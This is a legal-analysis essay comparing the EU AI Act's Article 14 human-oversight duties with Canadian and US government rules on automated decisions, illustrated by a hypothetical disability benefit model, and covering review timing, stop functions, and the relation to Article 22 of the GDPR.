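Article 14 requires effective human oversight without specifying whether a person must decide a case before the system's output takes effect. Canada's directive and the OMB memoranda can't settle this, because they aren't EU law. But officials in Ottawa and Washington faced the same problem, and their solutions suggest four inferences about the article:

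- The harder a harm is to reverse, the earlier a person must act.
- A person must confirm an output in advance only where the Act expressly requires it.
- If decisions come too fast for prior review, the stop function must work like a fail-safe.
- A human decision-maker doesn't take a system out of Article 14, but can take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR.

The duties in Article 14 begin in December 2027, so courts have not yet had to apply them. All four inferences are based on comparison with the Canadian and US rules and are not settled law.

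### Scholars on the timing of oversight

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, give the most direct answer, which is that a person does not seem to have to review and validate an output before it takes effect. They leave open whether someone must always oversee a system in real time or whether this depends on the system. They finished writing in April 2024, using the provisional text, but the wording on proportionate oversight and overrides is almost the same in the final Act.

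Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes people who shape a decision from people who correct it later. A caseworker who decides a renewal is a "first-degree" overseer, because the outcome could have been different without that person. An auditor who reads the letters a month later is a "second-degree" overseer. Laux leaves open whether an auditor's work counts as oversight under Article 14. The European Parliament had proposed that high-risk systems must allow a thorough investigation after an incident, which would have suggested that it does. The final article omits this, but it requires that an overseer be able to "reverse" an output, so oversight evidently includes some later correction.

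Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, studies how the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment make oversight effective, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). Fink also notes that the "human in the loop" can be an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews individual outputs or someone who can press stop. Enqvist (2023) examines who must oversee what, and when, in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*. Enqvist found gaps in the draft Act and warned against trusting providers too much to set up the means of oversight.

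Neither *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) nor *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) uses Canada's directive or the OMB memoranda in its arguments. Laux and Ruschemeier do borrow ideas for reducing bias, such as reminders and a slower pace of work, from efforts to deal with implicit bias in American courts. Green's survey of oversight policies includes Canada's directive, but Laux cites the survey as evidence that overseers often fail. Applying Canada's impact levels or the US fail-safe to Article 14 therefore goes beyond what these scholars have endorsed.

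### Whether Canada's levels can serve as a scale

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate" with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This implies a scale, but the Act doesn't contain one. Canada's rules set four impact levels and require a human to make the final decision at the upper two. The Act doesn't state that principle, though readers may be tempted to read it into Article 14.

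The EDPS takes a similar approach in its checklist for EU institutions. It recommends more formal and robust oversight for processing likely to create a high risk, and accepts lighter oversight for the rest. But the EDPS does not use the checklist to determine where the law requires a human.

One objection is that Canada's scale begins with trivial systems, while Article 14 covers only systems that the EU already considers high-risk. If all of these EU systems matched Canada's Levels III and IV, applying the Canadian rule would require a human to make the final decision for every one. Griesel and Matschak make the related point that, because every system under Article 14 is high-risk, the demands on oversight must generally be high, which leaves limited room for light measures.

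However, the EU classifies stand-alone systems mainly by their use, whereas Canada adds up points for many features, so the two classifications don't match that closely. The next table applies both to systems from the earlier examples. The EU column is an inference, except for the disability benefit model.

| System | Canadian level | EU class |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefit model, 92 points | III | High-risk |
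| The same model with 62 mitigation points | II | High-risk |
| Hypothetical benefit system with the worst possible effects but no points for data or technology | II | High-risk |
| Canada's model for recalculating employment insurance | I | Probably high-risk, because it affects how much benefit people receive |

So some systems under Article 14 would score Level II, and at least one real system might score Level I. This answers the objection, because high-risk systems still differ in risk, and a scale can measure those differences. But the EU can't simply adopt Canada's cut-offs. The employment insurance model closes some claims without an officer reading them, and Level I would allow this, even though an error could leave someone underpaid for years.

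Canada's deduction for mitigation fits Article 14 poorly as well. According to the European Commission's published text, oversight should address risks "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. Good documentation and privacy safeguards therefore can't replace oversight if they don't reduce the risk of a wrongful refusal. Better testing might justify lighter oversight if it makes wrongful refusals rarer. Griesel and Matschak report a similar idea from the Commission's expert group on AI, that intensive testing could compensate for weaker human supervision.

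Canada's scale also measures reversibility only weakly. If a question with four graded options is worth at most 4 points, the question about reversibility accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the 169 available, so the level depends much more on other factors. Autonomy, which Article 14(3) expressly mentions, matters even less. On the earlier estimate, a model that decides renewals on its own scores just two points more than one that recommends an outcome. A draft international standard described by Griesel and Matschak might measure autonomy better, because its levels run from no automation to systems that can change their own goals without outside control.

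The principle behind Canada's levels is more useful than the levels themselves. A simpler test compares two periods. Let $t_c$ be the time an agency needs to find and correct an error, and $t_h$ the time before the error causes harm that no correction can undo. Later review can be enough only if

$$t_c < t_h$$

Suppose a recipient who loses the disability benefit faces eviction after three months. An appeal takes four months, so reviewing the decision afterward won't prevent the eviction unless the agency speeds up appeals or keeps paying the benefit until the appeal ends.

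This suggests a narrower inference, that a person must be able to act before the harm becomes irreversible, which may or may not be before the decision takes effect. The agency also can't rely on an average for $t_h$. Someone with savings might manage for three months, while someone without them might be unable to buy medicine in the first week. The agency knows that many of its recipients have little money, so it should plan for people without savings.

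### Whether the named cases exclude a wider duty

The EU AI Act expressly requires prior human confirmation only for some biometric identifications. When a law states a rule for one case, lawyers often infer that the legislature didn't want the same rule elsewhere. On this reading, a benefit agency can choose when human review happens, provided its oversight is effective.

The drafting history supports this. In 2020, the year before it proposed the Act, the Commission gave examples of human oversight. Only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits, while software could reject a credit card application if a human could review it afterwards. Griesel and Matschak note that neither the Commission's proposal nor the Parliament's version required a human to validate decisions in advance in this way. They also describe a 2021 Commission plan under which a human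 should always make the final decision when AI is used in law enforcement, migration and asylum. The Act contains no such general rule for these fields, and it allows governments to set aside the two-person check there.

The 2020 examples can also support the opposite reading. The Commission considered a benefit refusal a suitable case for prior review. The legislature replaced a list of examples with a flexible standard, which can still lead to prior review when the facts justify it.

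The two-person rule is also weaker evidence than it seems. Laux observes that the draft gives no reason why biometrics need two overseers when other uses don't, and suggests that the rule may be meant to guard against one overseer with bad incentives. If so, the rule explains why one person isn't enough for biometrics, but it doesn't show that a benefit refusal can be issued without human review. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and gives the withdrawal of funds as an example.

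The best reply to the inference is that oversight has to be *effective*. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard for judging compliance with Article 14. In discussing automation bias, they argue that a provider that warns overseers about the bias but never checks whether the warning works has not done enough. Extending their argument to timing is a fairly small inference. If caseworkers correct refusals only after recipients have lost their homes, their review has neither prevented the harm nor done much to minimise it.

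Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), likewise question whether reviewing an automated decision afterwards can prevent the harm it causes. They write about the removal of online posts, where a late correction is usually less serious than a late benefit payment. They also cite the Court of Justice, which has held that people need stronger safeguards when an automated process interferes with their fundamental rights. But they don't assume that earlier human input is better, and argue that researchers must test its timing and quality.

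Prior review can be less effective than appeals. In the running example, 300 of the model's 1,500 recommended refusals are wrong, and caseworkers with six minutes per file notice 40 per cent of these errors. Suppose the agency offers appeals within two weeks, and 60 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal and win.

| Form of oversight | Corrected before payment stops | Corrected on appeal | Wrongful refusals left |
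|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review only | 120 | 0 | 180 |
| Fast appeals only | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Both | 120 | 108 | 72 |

With these invented figures, fast appeals correct more refusals than prior review does. But if only 20 per cent of the people appealed, fast appeals alone would leave 240 wrongful refusals. The rate could easily fall that low because some disabled people are too ill to appeal. An agency can't show that later review is effective unless it knows how many people use it, and it usually learns this only by rechecking refusals that nobody contested.

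Caseworkers may also make better use of the time before a decision by talking to the person affected. Fink doubts that people are good at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy, but thinks they can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. A caseworker who phones a recipient before refusing renewal might learn about a hospital stay or a medical report that rereading the file would not reveal. An agency that wants to protect recipients could therefore spend part of its review time on such calls.

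Article 14 doesn't require a human to decide every case in advance, but that doesn't mean later review is always enough. An agency that stops payments immediately and takes four months to decide an appeal would probably struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

### The stop function when decisions are fast

Some systems act too quickly for anyone to review each output. The 2024 OMB memorandum required a fail-safe where a person could not practicably step in immediately. Article 14(4) requires that people be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If we read these together, the stop must limit the harm as well as halt the software.

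Suppose the benefit model processes all 10,000 renewals overnight and someone discovers a serious fault at nine the next morning. Simply stopping the model then would be too late. To halt safely, the system should hold any unsent letters, keep the affected payments running and return the files to caseworkers. The provider has to design these functions in advance, because nobody can add them while payments are stopping.

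Griesel and Matschak explain that the reference to a safe state matters in medicine because switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. The Parliament also wanted an exception to human interference where it would increase the risk or harm performance, but the final text omits it. Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand. Laux notes that some automated flight systems can override a pilot to prevent human error. He thought such automation could be compatible with Article 14 for some steps, especially if the Parliament's exception became law. Without the exception, a provider has less support in the text for excluding people from a decision.

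The wording of Article 14 complicates the comparison with the US rule, because Article 14(4) describes what a person must be able to do, whereas a fail-safe is most useful when no person can act in time. The Act mentions fail-safe plans in Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, which suggests that they aren't part of human oversight. However, Griesel and Matschak point to a recital under which systems should have built-in limits that they can't override.

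The agency could use such a limit without abandoning human control. The model recommends about six refusals per working day, so its provider could make it pause after 15 refusals in a day until a caseworker has checked them. A person would set the limit and decide whether to restart the model, but the pause would happen even if nobody had noticed a problem. An automatic pause goes beyond the wording on the stop function, so the agency might defend it more easily as one of the measures providers build in under Article 14(3).

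The 2024 memorandum is a better guide to reading Article 14 than M-25-21, which lets an agency cite its existing practices as a reason to have no fail-safe. Article 14 has qualifications about feasibility and proportionality, but it doesn't let a deployer keep a harmful practice just because it already exists.

An agency also shouldn't use a stop function as an excuse to avoid prior review. If it sends thousands of letters overnight, it has chosen that speed. Laux warns that oversight would be a "very thin requirement" if pressing stop were enough.

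Staff also have to be willing to stop the system. The EDPS recommends giving them formal authority to halt a whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. A junior caseworker who finds the same error in five refusals should be able to pause the model the same day, even if the agency then misses its monthly target.

### What a human's presence changes

A system is still covered by the rules in Canada and, in principle, in the US when a caseworker signs the decision, although the Office of Personnel Management's guidance on hiring weakens the US position.

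According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act contain no exemption for a human in the loop. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* adds that complying with the rules still requires human involvement. By contrast, the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a caseworker genuinely makes the decision.

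The difference suggests that Article 22 of the GDPR mainly determines whether a person has to decide, while Article 14 of the AI Act helps ensure that the person can do it properly. Levitina reads Article 22 as requiring human review before the final decision, or human intervention afterwards where the law permits automated decisions. Levitina finds oversight under the AI Act broader but less precise, and suggests that human intervention under Article 22 may be one example of it. If that is right, it is less surprising that Article 14 has no general rule on timing, because the EU already had one for many decisions about individuals.

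Meeting the AI Act's duties doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after *SCHUFA*, a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their AI Act duties on automation bias and staffing. If the benefit agency's caseworkers accept nearly every refusal the model recommends, the agency could still need a law that authorises automated decisions, even if it has trained them well.

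The division of work stops applying once such a law exists, because Article 22 then no longer requires a caseworker to decide first. The timing question again depends on Article 14 and the safeguards in the national law. Comparing $t_c$ and $t_h$ would be most useful in this situation. A law that allowed automatic refusals but kept payments running during an appeal would leave much less risk for human oversight to address than one that stopped payments immediately.

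A rule that applies whether or not a human is involved also has a practical advantage for the person affected. Levitina warns that organisations may use superficial human involvement to claim that Article 22 doesn't apply, and then not tell people about the automation. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. The AI Act's duty to inform people helps a little, because someone who learns that a model recommended a refusal at least knows what to ask about. People can also obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

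The Act's exceptions for tools that don't materially influence a decision remain a weak point. Laux and Ruschemeier object that an exempt tool isn't covered by the safeguards against automation bias, even though people may rely on it too much. They propose requiring providers to check those safeguards before claiming an exception. This could matter for a tool that compares the agency's past decisions to find inconsistencies.

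### Limits of the comparison

The Canadian and US rules are administrative instructions, and EU courts have no duty to follow them. At most, a lawyer could cite them to show that a requirement is workable. If Canadian departments can arrange for a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, an EU agency will find it harder to argue that this is impossible. But a Canadian rule can't show that the EU legislature intended Article 14 to require the same.

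The Canadian and US rules also bind only government. Article 14 applies equally to private banks and employers, which may not owe people the procedural fairness that a Canadian department does. It also applies to products such as medical devices, which may involve no administrative decision. The Canadian comparison is therefore much more useful for a benefits office than for a manufacturer.

Neither regime divides its duties between a provider and a deployer as the AI Act does, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. A Canadian department is responsible for having a human make the final decision, whether it built the model or bought it. Article 14 is mainly about design. A provider can build a screen that holds every refusal until a caseworker confirms it, but it can't hire the caseworkers or give them 30 minutes per file.

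Griesel and Matschak point out that deployers depend on the provider's choice of oversight measures. Laux and Ruschemeier find a similar mismatch with automation bias. The Act expressly makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it, such as workload. They argue that deployers should share the duty.

Suppose a company sells the benefit model with a 48-hour hold on refusals, and the agency sets the hold to zero. The company has made prior review possible, so it may well have complied with Article 14. Whether the agency has broken the law depends on the instructions for use and its duties under Article 26. Anyone who argues that the Act requires a human to make the final decision therefore has to show both that the provider must make this possible and that the deployer must do it. The Canadian rule supports only the idea that a person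 should decide.

### The disability benefit model under the three regimes

Suppose the agency still wants the model to decide all 10,000 renewals without a caseworker. In an EU country with no law authorising automated decisions, a person would have to make every decision, whether to renew or refuse, much as at Level III in Canada. This requirement would come from Article 22 of the GDPR, not from Article 14. If national law did authorise automated decisions, the agency could probably let the model renew payments on its own, but a person would have to review refusals before they took effect or correct wrong ones fast enough to prevent lasting harm.

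In the table, "inference" marks answers that no text or ruling settles. National benefits law may require more than any of these rules.

| Question | Canada | US, M-25-21 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the rules classify the model? | Level III at 92 points, or Level II with 62 mitigation points | High-impact | High-risk |
| Would a caseworker's decision take it out of the rules? | No | Not automatically, but independent review might support a finding that the use isn't high-impact | No under the AI Act; yes under Article 22 of the GDPR if the caseworker genuinely decides |
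| May the model refuse a renewal alone? | No at Level III; yes at Level II | Yes, if other oversight is suitable | Only if a law authorises it, and then only if the agency can prevent lasting harm (inference) |
| May the model renew a payment alone? | No at Level III; yes at Level II | Yes, if other oversight is suitable | Only if a law authorises it; Article 14 probably adds no prior human decision (inference) |
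| What if the model makes many wrong refusals overnight? | At Level III, none takes effect until a caseworker decides | A fail-safe must limit the harm, where practicable | Staff must be able to stop the model safely, which should include keeping payments running (inference) |
| What must the agency tell a refused recipient? | That it uses the system, and why it refused renewal | The memorandum requires no notice of the refusal | That it uses the system and, on request, what role the system played |
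| Who must arrange the human's role? | The department | The agency | The provider through design and the deployer through staffing; an agency that builds its own model is both |
| When do the duties apply? | Now | Now | Article 22 now; Article 14 from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for a model already in service whose design doesn't change significantly |
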